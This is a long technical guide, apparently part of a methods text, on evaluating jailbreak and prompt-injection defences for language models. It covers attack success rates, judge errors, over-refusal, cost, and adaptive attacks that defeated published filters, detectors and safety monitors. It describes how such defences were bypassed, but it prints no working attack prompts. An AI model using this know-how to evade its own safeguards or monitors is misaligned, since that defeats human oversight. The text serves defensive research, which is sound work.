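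| Measure | How to calculate it | Prompts to use |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Harmful answers that reach the user, divided by attacks sent | Attacks |
| Pass rate | Attacks the detector lets through, divided by attacks sent | Attacks |
| False positive rate | Harmless requests the defence blocks, divided by harmless requests sent | Ordinary and borderline requests |
| Extra delay | Average response time with the defence, minus the average without it | Mainly harmless requests |
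| Memory overhead | Peak GPU memory with the defence, minus the peak without it | The longest prompts in the test |
| Token-time ratio | Average time per token with the defence, divided by the average without it | A fixed mix of both kinds |

Some papers report a defence success rate, which is 100% minus the ASR, or a true positive rate (TPR), which is 100% minus the pass rate. A decoding-time defence has no pass rate. Its false positives are harmless requests that the undefended model answers and the defended one refuses.

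### TERM as an example of a controlled comparison

TERM uses attention, the part of a model that gives each earlier token a weight when processing a new one. At one layer, TERM measures how evenly the model spreads these weights and compares the result with the same measurement at the end of the prompt. It keeps a running score C, between 0 and 1, that tends to rise when attention becomes more spread out. It then multiplies the layer's changes to the most recent hidden states by 1 − 9C, with a minimum of −1. At C = 0.05 the layer makes 55% of its usual change, and above about 0.11 the change reverses direction.

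Dang and colleagues tested TERM and seven other defences on three models. For each model, they tested every defence with the same attacks, decoding settings, answer limit and judge. The table shows their results converted to attack success rates, averaged over seven kinds of attack. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model did not properly answer, averaged over two test sets.

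| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, TERM | Over-refusal, no defence | Over-refusal, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

The matched settings make it unlikely that easier prompts or a more lenient judge explain these large differences. The choice of TERM's own settings is less well controlled. Dang and colleagues tried different values on Llama-3.1-8B, and in two of these sweeps their standard values gave the lowest over-refusal on XSTest, with rates across the two ranging from 1.2% to 6.0%. XSTest is also one of the two test sets, so if they chose the values for this reason, the 1.2% result is probably too optimistic. The other test set, OKTest, was not part of the sweeps, and over-refusal there also fell, from 4.0% to 1.7%, which is somewhat reassuring.

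### Deciding which answers are harmful

A keyword judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This is fast, takes little compute and is easy to repeat. A model judge assesses whether the answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the attacker's goal and the model's answer, asked for a score from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a successful attack.

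Xu and colleagues measured attack success rates with a keyword judge, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase, and had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 to 5. The two judges sometimes disagreed sharply. With retokenization, a defence that splits the prompt into different tokens, the keyword judge counted 40% of DeepInception attacks on Llama 2 as successes, but the average harm score was only 1.16. At most 4% of the answers could have scored 5, even if all the others scored 1, so most of the 40% must have contained little or no harm.

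The keyword judge can also miss harmful answers. On undefended Vicuna, it counted 40% of the Template attacks as successful, while the average harm score from GPT-4 was 3.63 out of 5. If the other 60% had all received the lowest score, 1, the average could have been at most 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. An average of 3.63 requires at least 66% of the answers to score above 1, so GPT-4 must have rated many answers as at least somewhat harmful even though they contained a refusal phrase.

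This error is especially likely with SafeDecoding, because a keyword judge looks for phrases that begin with the same words SafeDecoding promotes. The judge may be measuring whether SafeDecoding changed the opening of an answer rather than whether it prevented a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues checked 250 SafeDecoding answers and found 31 that first refused and then complied. A keyword judge would probably count all 31 as failed attacks.

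These 31 answers probably did not come evenly from all the models. With SafeDecoding on Vicuna, the average harm scores for the six attacks were between 1.08 and 1.44, so few of Vicuna's answers can have been fully harmful. The example Xu and colleagues print comes from another model, Guanaco.

For a decoding-time defence, the evaluator should have a model judge read every complete answer. A refusal at the start could mislead this judge too, so it is worth judging a sample again with the opening refusal removed. People should also check some answers without knowing which defence produced them. Saving all the answers lets other researchers apply a different judge later, for example if a company changes or withdraws the original judge.

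### Results of the guardrail benchmark

The table gives the attack success rates that Wang and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version of GuardReasoner that reads only prompts had the lowest average rate of any defence.

| Attack | Attempts | No defence | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 1,000 | 7.8% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
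| GCG | 100 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP* | 100 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer* | 100 | 49.0% | 45.0% | 36.0% | 1.0% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Bengali prompts | 315 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| ActorAttack | 600 | 22.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| X-Teaming* | 100 | 91.0% | 95.0% | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Average | | 23.7% | 22.4% | 14.8% | 13.5% |

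\* Attacks that searched for new prompts against each defence.

GradSafe barely improved on the undefended model. Gradient Cuff came close to GuardReasoner on average. It did better against DrAttack, which splits a request into less obvious parts, but far worse against LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates human-written jailbreaks.

The averages give each attack equal weight, so 100 X-Teaming conversations count as much as 1,000 jailbreaks collected online. Counting every attempt equally would lower the undefended rate from 23.7% to about 16% and Gradient Cuff's from 14.8% to about 8%. Either method is acceptable, but an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

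Wang and colleagues also averaged five measures into an overall score: average ASR, average pass rate, delay, memory and false positives. They first rescaled each measure so that the best defence got 1 and the worst got 0. The next table lists all 13 entries by ASR. SelfDefend uses a second language model to check the prompt for harmful passages ("direct") or for its underlying intent.

| Defence | Average ASR | Average pass rate | Rank on overall score |
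|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 13 |
| GuardReasoner, answers | 14.1% | 14.1% | 11 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.3% | 35.2% | 6 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 26.9% | 5 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 15.0% | 36.1% | 3 |
| WildGuard, answers | 15.8% | 15.8% | 4 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 16.0% | 42.5% | 8 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 1 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 64.0% | 10 |
| Llama Guard, answers | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2 |
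| Llama Guard, prompts | 22.7% | 70.4% | 7 |
| Perplexity Filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 12 |

The defence with the lowest ASR ranks last on the overall score, mainly because it is slow and uses a lot of memory. Perplexity Filter ranks four places higher even though it did not lower the average ASR. The overall score lets speed and low memory use make up for poor protection, so most operators would learn more from the separate measures.

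The pass rates are not all comparable either. For defences that read answers, the pass rate always equals the ASR, because Wang and colleagues count a pass only when the defence misses a harmful answer. For defences that read prompts, they count any attack that gets past the detector as a pass, even if the model then refuses. WildGuard's pass rates of 35.2% and 15.8% therefore measure different things.

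SmoothLLM's result is suspicious. ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, succeeded 22.7% of the time without a defence and 89.3% of the time with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM's pass rate was also 89.3%, so every attempt it allowed counted as a success. SmoothLLM might have made the model much less safe, but a fault in how the program handled the conversations seems at least as likely. Without ActorAttack, SmoothLLM's average would be about 23%, slightly below the undefended model's 24%.

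### Measuring detection and success together

Measuring the undefended model's ASR and the detector's pass rate separately, then multiplying them, saves work but can badly underestimate how many attacks succeed against the defended model. In the GCG results, 13% of the attacks succeeded on the undefended model, and Gradient Cuff let 14% through, which gives an estimate of 0.13 × 0.14 = 0.018, or about 2%. When Wang and colleagues measured the two together, 8% of the attacks passed Gradient Cuff and produced a harmful answer, more than four times the estimate.

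Multiplying works only if attacks that fool the model pass the detector at the same rate as other attacks. The GCG results can be written as counts because there were 100 attempts, assuming the model gave the same answers with and without Gradient Cuff.

| | Harmful answer | No harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff allows | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Gradient Cuff blocks | 5 | 81 | 86 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

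Gradient Cuff detected 86% of all the attacks, but only five of the 13 that worked, or 38%. This is probably because its refusal check blocks prompts that the model usually refuses, so it easily catches attacks that would have failed anyway. The pattern was even more extreme for GradSafe, which blocked 23 of the 100 GCG attacks but left the success rate at 13%.

This estimate can also be too high. For ActorAttack, multiplying Gradient Cuff's pass rate of 64.8% by the undefended ASR of 22.7% gives 14.7%, but the measured ASR was 11.8%. Gradient Cuff stopped a larger share of the attacks that work without a defence than of those that fail. An evaluator therefore can't correct the estimate by always adjusting it in the same direction.

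Zhang and colleagues use this kind of multiplication in a June 2026 paper. They define an evasion attack success rate, eASR, as the chance that an attack both succeeds against the model and escapes detection:

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR)

The formula is exact if the TPR is measured only on attacks that succeeded. Gradient Cuff's TPR on those attacks is 38%, so the formula gives 13% × (1 − 0.38), or 8%, which matches the measured rate. Using its 86% TPR for all attacks produces the mistaken 2%.

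Zhang and colleagues measured the TPR on 500 prompts that they describe as jailbreak instances, so it is unclear whether all 500 had succeeded. They report an ASR of 72% and a TPR of 76% on Llama 2 for their own detector, MTK, which tracks a prompt's hidden states from layer to layer. The formula gives 17%. If both rates come from the same prompts and some of the attacks had failed, the true figure could be as high as 24%, which is the share of attacks that the detector missed.

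This uncertainty does not change the order of the detectors in that test. If shares a and b of the prompts meet two conditions, at least a + b − 1 meet both. For each of the other four detectors, at least 39% of the attacks on Llama 2 must therefore have both succeeded and escaped detection, compared with at most 24% for MTK. Separate rates can sometimes support a ranking even when they can't give the exact joint rate.

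Measuring the joint rate takes little extra work for a detector that reads only the prompt. The evaluator runs the undefended model on every attack, including the ones the detector blocks, and saves the answer, the judge's verdict and the detector's raw score for each. The evaluator can then calculate the joint rate at any threshold without running the model again. A decoding-time defence changes the answers, so it needs a new run for each setting.

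### Harmless and borderline requests

A defence can achieve a low ASR by blocking almost everything, so the evaluator also has to send harmless requests. Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

Gradient Cuff had the highest false positive rate on the ordinary instructions, at 8.3%. Anthropic's system for Claude flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The two figures come from different kinds of prompts, but 8.3% would be hard to accept in a public product. It is also above the 5% limit in Gradient Cuff's main experiments, so a threshold set specifically for Llama 3 might have lowered it.

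On OR-Bench, the direct version of SelfDefend did worst, at 22.1%. The rescaled scores imply that Gradient Cuff blocked at least about 10% of these prompts and GradSafe at least about 3%.

Testing only on ordinary prompts can miss this problem. Zhang and colleagues set several detectors to block about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested them on OR-Bench with the same thresholds. Gradient Cuff's false positive rate rose to 12%, and SelfDefend's to 55%. Giving Gradient Cuff borderline prompts as harmless examples during set-up lowered its false positive rate to 8%, but also lowered the share of attacks it caught from 90% to 85%.

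False positive rates also don't count bad answers that aren't refusals. Dang and colleagues tested ROSE, a decoding-time defence that steers the model away from the words it would choose under a deliberately unsafe system prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROSE's over-refusal rate was only 3%, compared with 5% for the undefended model. But on ordinary instructions, a judge preferred ROSE's answers to the undefended model's only about 1% of the time. A fault in the set-up could also produce a result this poor, but an evaluator who measured only refusals would miss the problem whatever its cause.

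TERM won 51.9% of the same comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B, where 50% means equal quality, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91.1% to 87.3%. Maths and coding questions are useful in a test because a program can mark them, and because small changes to the model's calculations may do more damage there than in conversation.

### Time and memory

Extra delay and the token-time ratio measure different kinds of slowdown. Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds per token and writes a 300-token answer in six seconds. A defence with a token-time ratio of 1.07 adds 0.42 seconds, spread over the whole answer. A detector that checks the prompt for 0.42 seconds before the model starts adds the same total, but the user sees a blank screen during that time. The evaluator should therefore also record the time until the first token.

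The token-time ratio allows for differences in answer length, which matters because refusals are usually short and a defence that causes more of them can appear to make the model faster. Xu and colleagues measured SafeDecoding's slowdowns of 7% and 3% this way, using ten harmful prompts from each attack and 20 harmless ones. However, a perplexity filter had a ratio of 0.88 on both models, even though it adds work and should not make tokens faster. The filter may have returned stock refusals almost instantly for the prompts it blocked, or the timings may have varied between runs. Timing the undefended model several times would show whether a 3% or 7% difference exceeds normal variation.

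Dang and colleagues used 90 fixed prompts in the same order for every defence. With TERM, Llama-3.1-8B produced 45.03 tokens per second, or 94.3% of its normal speed, which is a token-time ratio of about 1.06.

An evaluation should measure extra delay mainly on harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues found that some prompt filters had a negative delay on attacks, because blocking a prompt saves the time the model would have spent answering it. Gradient Cuff delays ordinary users the most, because its refusal check can stop an attack early, while a harmless prompt usually goes on to the much slower gradient check.

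Most defences in the benchmark added no more than half a second on harmless prompts. Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner were the slowest, though the exact order is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe the prompt-reading version of GuardReasoner as especially slow, but the answer-reading version ranks last in their rescaled scores.

Gradient Cuff added almost no memory because it uses the model that is already running. GradSafe used more memory than several defences that load a separate language model, as expected for a method that needs a full set of gradients. Time and memory measurements should come from the same run, since an operator can often trade one for the other, for example by generating Gradient Cuff's answers in parallel.

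### Common faults and their signs

Several mistakes can produce believable results, so it helps to check for them before the main test.

| Fault | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | The undefended model rambles, writes the user's next message or refuses far less than published results suggest | Print the exact text that goes into the model and compare it with the developer's example |
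| Threshold tuned on test data | The false positive rate matches its target almost exactly, then rises on new prompts | Run the final settings once on prompts that nobody has used |
| Truncated answers | Many answers stop at exactly the token limit | Double the limit on a sample and see whether the ASR changes |
| Serving library bypasses the defence | Answers are identical with and without the defence, and there is no extra delay | Use an extreme setting that should change every answer |
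| Broken output | The ASR is close to zero, but so is the quality of ordinary answers | Read 20 answers to harmless prompts |

The serving library is a particular risk for white-box defences. Libraries that run models quickly often replace the standard code for choosing tokens or computing attention, so a defence attached to that code may never run, and the program may not report an error. Fast attention code also often avoids storing the attention weights, which TERM has to read. Dang and colleagues used the slower standard attention code in their comparison of warning signals. An evaluator who needs a fast library for the main test should first run about 50 prompts through both the fast and the standard code and compare the detector scores as well as the answers.

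## Testing against attackers who know the defence

A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed to get past it. Sending the same static prompts to every defence allows a fair comparison, but a low attack success rate (ASR) then shows only that the defence stops those prompts. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, so evaluators have to test a defence against attackers who do the same before calling it robust.

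### Why static results can be too good

SPD, which reads the probabilities of the first few tokens, shows that a defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still miss others. Candogan and colleagues trained several versions of it with different attacks on Vicuna. The version trained only on GCG caught 98% of new GCG attacks and none of the AutoDAN attacks. The version trained only on AutoDAN did the reverse. The version trained on both caught more than 95% of each, but only 13% of attacks from PAIR, which it had not seen. An evaluator who tested it with just GCG and AutoDAN would have missed this weakness. Candogan and colleagues point out that retraining SPD takes seconds, which helps once the operator has examples of the new attack.

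Some static tests also use prompts that favour the defence. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) proposes a white-box defence that sharpens the model's attention, and compares it with other defences on a fixed set of already successful prompts from four known attacks. This gives every defence something to prevent, but prompts tuned to an undefended model can be fragile, and almost any change to the model's calculations may break some of them. An adaptive attacker would tune new prompts to the changed model.

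A static test can even give a perfect score to a defence that does nothing. Nasr and colleagues tried a standard set of prompt injections on GPT-5 Mini, and none succeeded, with or without a defence, so a useless filter would have scored an ASR of 0%. An adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model.

### Twelve defences re-tested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model improves through trial and error), automated search and human testers, choosing the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence.

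| Defence | What it does | Adaptive ASR | Internal access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 99% | None |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 95% | None |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% | Gradients, to find the prompt |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% | Weights, for training |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested | Weights, for training |
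| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% | Weights, for training |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 90% | None |
| Prompt Guard | Filters text | 94% | None |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% | None |
| Model Armor | Filters text | 90% | None |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested | None |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a different request and compares the actions | 95% | None |

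The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's comes from tests with Llama-3.3-70B. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

Four of the 12 defences (RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) needed internal access to the model, but only during set-up. Data Sentinel also involves training, but of a separate detector. None of the 12 controls decoding or reads logits, gradients or hidden states while the model answers. The study therefore did not test SafeDecoding, SPD, GradSafe, Gradient Cuff, TrajGuard or any similar defence. It tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injections. The results are strong evidence that static tests can mislead, but only indirect evidence about white-box defences that work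 while the model is running.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) re-tested JBShield, a hidden-state detector with a reported attack success rate of 0%, and measured an average of 46.2% on Llama-3-8B. Their own replacement had a rate of 7% and required 13 times as much computation from the attacker. They also cite Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed several hidden-state detectors, including some based on Mahalanobis distance. TrajGuard uses the same distance, but it would need its own test because it follows the whole answer and has a judge as a second step.

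Adaptive tests still need an undefended baseline and harmless requests. The baseline shows that PIGuard lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few operators would accept for that improvement in safety.

### Planning an adaptive test

The evaluation plan should state separately what the attacker knows about the defence, what they can access in the model, and what they learn after each attempt, because these can differ. For example, the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* received each filter's confidence score, which a company would be unlikely to show its users. Saying only that the attacker had "black-box access" would omit this detail.

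**Budget.** An attacker with more attempts has more chances to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 0.4% of submissions succeeded when MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 11.1% without MELON. At 0.4%, 500 attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer. The evaluator should therefore report the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded after, for example, 1, 10, 100 and 800 attempts.

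Every defence should face the same number of attempts, although this can be expensive when the defence is slow. Gradient Cuff may generate 110 answers to check one prompt, so 800 attempts at a single harmful request could take 88,000 answers. If the evaluator cuts the number of attempts to save money, Gradient Cuff will look more robust because it is slow. It would be better to test fewer harmful requests and keep the full number of attempts for each.

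For attacks that use gradients, the evaluator should also report computing time, since a single step can involve hundreds of trial prompts. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if an attacker can beat it in a day with a cluster of GPUs. That standard is sensible for the most serious harms, but an operator worried about casual misuse may still value a defence that increases the time an attack takes from a few minutes to a day.

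An attack succeeds only if the same attempt produces a harmful answer and avoids detection. Otherwise, an attacker program could score well by writing harmless prompts that pass the detector, or harmful ones that the detector blocks. If a monitor can interrupt the model, the evaluator should also judge any text the user saw before the interruption.

Attacker programs often find mistakes in the scoring. In the StruQ test, the program learned to get a high score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand. The judge that scores the test should also be different from any judge inside the defence, because two copies of the same judge will probably make the same mistakes.

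**Automated and human testers.** Programs can make thousands of attempts, while people can notice weaknesses that a program was not set up to look for. Nasr and colleagues compared the two in 29 scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, but this comparison favours the humans because many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

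Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences when participants choose what to attack. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of human submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard in place and 9.3% without it. The higher rate is probably due to different participants or more practice, not to Prompt Guard itself. An evaluator can reduce this problem by randomly assigning testers to the defended or undefended model and giving them equal time.

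A small laboratory may not be able to pay for a competition. Nasr and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose a defence should spend some time trying to break it themselves, since they know it best, then release the code so that others can try. Releasing the code matters because researchers have less reason than others do to keep looking for weaknesses in their own work.

### When an adaptive attack fails

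An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on Llama 2 with a version of GCG adapted to get a harmful answer while keeping the model's token probabilities close to those for harmless prompts. This attack did not succeed on any harmful request in their dataset within 500 steps, and it failed again with a second random seed. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded in 20 to 300 steps.

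Candogan and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because a harmful answer is unnatural for the model and this will show in its probabilities. If so, SPD would be very hard to evade. But their own measurements give a reason to doubt the attack, which used the distance from an average harmless prompt as a stand-in for SPD's classification. Individual harmless prompts had distances between 0.03 and 0.62, and ordinary GCG attacks between 0.2 and 0.5. By this measure, ordinary attacks already looked harmless, yet SPD caught nearly all of them. The second aim may therefore have made the attack worse at jailbreaking Llama 2 without making it better at evading SPD.

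The attack never produced a harmful answer, so the test doesn't show whether SPD would have caught one. Vicuna, which is much easier to jailbreak, would be a useful control. If the adapted attack failed there too, the attack would probably be at fault. If it got harmful answers from Vicuna and SPD caught them, that would be much better evidence for SPD.

The word "adaptive" in a results table also needs checking. Candogan and colleagues tested SPD on a set of prompts labelled "Adaptive", and the version trained on GCG and PAIR caught 92% of them. But these prompts came from an earlier paper and were adapted to particular models, not to SPD.

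A failed attack gives limited reassurance, even if it was well designed. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, but that limit applies only to the attack tested. JBShield's original 0% and its replacement's 7% both came from adaptive tests. Derya and Sunar designed the replacement and tested it themselves.

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs such as images altered slightly to fool a classifier, offers two checks for a weak attack.

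**An attack's success rate should rise with the number of attempts.** An attacker with 800 attempts can do everything an attacker with 100 can, and more. If the success rate stays flat well below 100%, the search may be stuck. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that running more searches in parallel would help more than making each one longer. An evaluator who sees a plateau should restart the attack from several different points before attributing the plateau to the defence.

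An attacker with a model's weights can still send it ordinary text, so their best result should be at least as good as a text-only attacker's. If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, the white-box attack is probably weak.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the SafeDecoding team) tried nine attacks on undefended models, using 60 harmful questions, and concluded that white-box attacks were less effective than black-box ones.

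| Attack | Uses model internals | ASR on Vicuna | ASR on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70.0% | 13.3% |
| GCG | Yes | 55.0% | 28.3% |
| TAP | No | 83.3% | 38.3% |
| PAIR | No | 95.0% | 73.3% |
| GPTFuzz | No | 100% | 43.3% |
| 78 ready-made templates | No | 100% | 83.3% |
| Jailbroken, a set of prompt formats | No | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInception | No | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | No, but needs control of the settings | 90.0% | 71.7% |

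An attacker with the weights could have used the Jailbroken prompts and succeeded on every question with either model. The poor results of two particular white-box attacks therefore don't show that access to the weights is of little use. Xu and colleagues also suggest that better safety training could make white-box attacks much less effective. That may be true, but low success rates from weak attacks are poor evidence for it.

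The limit on attack steps probably explains part of the result. Xu and colleagues limited the attacks that generate new prompts to 75 steps per question. In a pilot on Llama 2, this was too few for GCG to succeed on most questions, so they allowed it 500 steps on that model. They kept the limit of 75 on Vicuna, where GCG's 55% might have risen with more steps. They also note that AutoDAN's developers made significant updates to its code after the tests. Anyone testing a defence with either attack under these conditions could easily credit the defence for the attack's own weakness.

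The second check is particularly useful for defences that give an attacker no usable gradient, such as Gradient Cuff. A gradient-based attack might fail against them for this reason alone. If a text-only search or a human tester then succeeds, the first result overstated the protection.

### Whether attackers would really know so much

The usual objection to these tests is that a real attacker on a hosted model would not have the weights, the detector's score or its threshold, and that the company could ban their account after a few suspicious prompts. The objection is stronger for white-box defences than for text filters, because it seems much harder to evade a hidden-state detector without seeing any hidden states.

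Nasr and colleagues follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Attackers can learn how a defence works from published papers, former employees, or trial and error, and the company can't easily tell when they have. If a defence works only while its design is secret, an evaluator has no good way to estimate how long the protection will last.

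Attackers may also need less knowledge than the objection assumes. MELON relies partly on attackers not knowing about a hidden request. On Llama-3.3-70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full access to the paper and code. Participants in the human competition did not know whether a defence was in place, but together they beat all 29 scenarios in the comparison.

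These results come from defences that work on text, so they don't show how well white-box defences would hold up. Full knowledge of the defence also raised attack success against MELON by 19 percentage points. In Anthropic's red-teaming of its probe-based system, only one attack got detailed answers to most of the questions. That is useful evidence about the risk from outsiders, even if an attacker with Claude's weights might do better.

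An evaluator can avoid having to choose by testing two attackers and reporting their results side by side.

| | Text-only attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | A defence may be present | Its design, code, settings and threshold |
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers | Full weights |
| Feedback on each attempt | The answer or refusal | Also the detector's score |
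| Budget per harmful request | 800 attempts | 800 attempts, plus a stated amount of computing time |

Suppose the text-only attacker succeeds on 5% of requests and the informed attacker on 60%. The defence may be worth using on a closed model, but its protection depends heavily on secrecy, so the company should plan for a leak. If both succeed on about 5%, and the attacks pass the two checks, the case for the defence is much stronger. If the text-only attacker succeeds more often than the informed one, the informed attack is too weak to support conclusions about the worst case, so the evaluator should improve it before reporting a result.

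If the hosted model is open-weight, the informed attacker's result should come first, even if the company keeps its threshold secret.

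## Reporting results and limiting the claims

### Defences that cannot run on every model

A table that compares white-box and black-box defences usually has gaps, because outsiders can't run a defence on a closed model if it needs hidden states or gradients. How an evaluator handles the gaps can change which defence looks better. In this invented example, a black-box defence was run on five models and a white-box defence on three.

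| Attack success rate | Open A | Open B | Open C | Closed D | Closed E | Mean of all results | Mean on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box defence | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 30% |
| White-box defence | 15% | 25% | 35% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 25% | 25% |

On every model tested with both defences, the attack success rate was five percentage points lower with the white-box defence. Its overall mean is still higher, at 25% against 19%, because the black-box defence's mean includes two closed models on which few attacks succeed. Those models might have resisted nearly as many attacks with no added defence. If their undefended rates were 3% and 4%, the black-box defence prevented only one attack in a hundred on each.

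The evaluator should therefore compare the two defences on A, B and C only, and show the closed-model results without averaging them in. Entering zeros for the white-box defence would lower its mean to 15% and credit it with perfect protection on two models it never ran on. A reader can't tell from a blank cell whether the defence could not run, the program crashed or nobody tried.

In a results table, "not applicable" should mean that the defence needs access the evaluator could not get. A note should name the missing access, because the developer of model D may well be able to run the defence. If the evaluator skipped a test to save money, the cell should say "not tested", and if the program crashed, it should say "failed". A reduced version of a defence needs its own row. For example, SPD's results on GPT-4 use only five token probabilities per position, so they don't belong in the row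 for full SPD.

When several defences each lack results on different models, there may be very few models that all of them ran on. The evaluator can then compare two defences at a time on the models both ran on, but should not merge these comparisons into one ranking, since each uses a different set of models.

The black-box defence does have an advantage in this example, because a customer can use it with D and E. That advantage belongs in a separate column on access. The survey by Wang and colleagues has such a column, which marks GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and JBShield as unable to run on models whose internals are hidden.

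### Rates that measure different things

Two attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a comparison is valid only if both rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one.

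Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 answers per request for the first attack and judged the most promising one, but generated only one answer per request for the second. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap may mostly reflect the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful.

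Evaluators can easily compare defences using rates that were counted differently. For example, an evaluator might sample ten answers per prompt from a closed model but take one greedy answer from an open one. Reports should therefore state the counting rule for each rate, such as "the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in ten".

Results also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found many that a model could answer without breaking any company's rules. Of the ten on political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, so a defence that lets the other nine through has not necessarily failed.

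Judges can also make different mistakes on different systems. If a is the true ASR, t the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful, then on average

measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first system, but 90% and 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. A defence that changes how answers are worded could cause similar errors, so people should label a random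 sample of answers for each combination of model and defence.

Those labels can also correct the measured rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests on a model judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Prediction-powered inference instead estimates the judge's bias from a small human-labelled sample. Suppose a judge labels 10% of 500 answers harmful. People then read a random 100 of the 500 and label 14 harmful, while the judge had labelled nine of the same 100 harmful. The judge's rate is five points too low in this sample, so the simplest correction raises the estimate from 10% to 15%. The interval around 15% must also allow for the uncertainty in the correction.

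Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but that would be far too few to evaluate a strong defence. If 4% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 15 will contain none more than half the time.

### Intervals for small numbers of attacks

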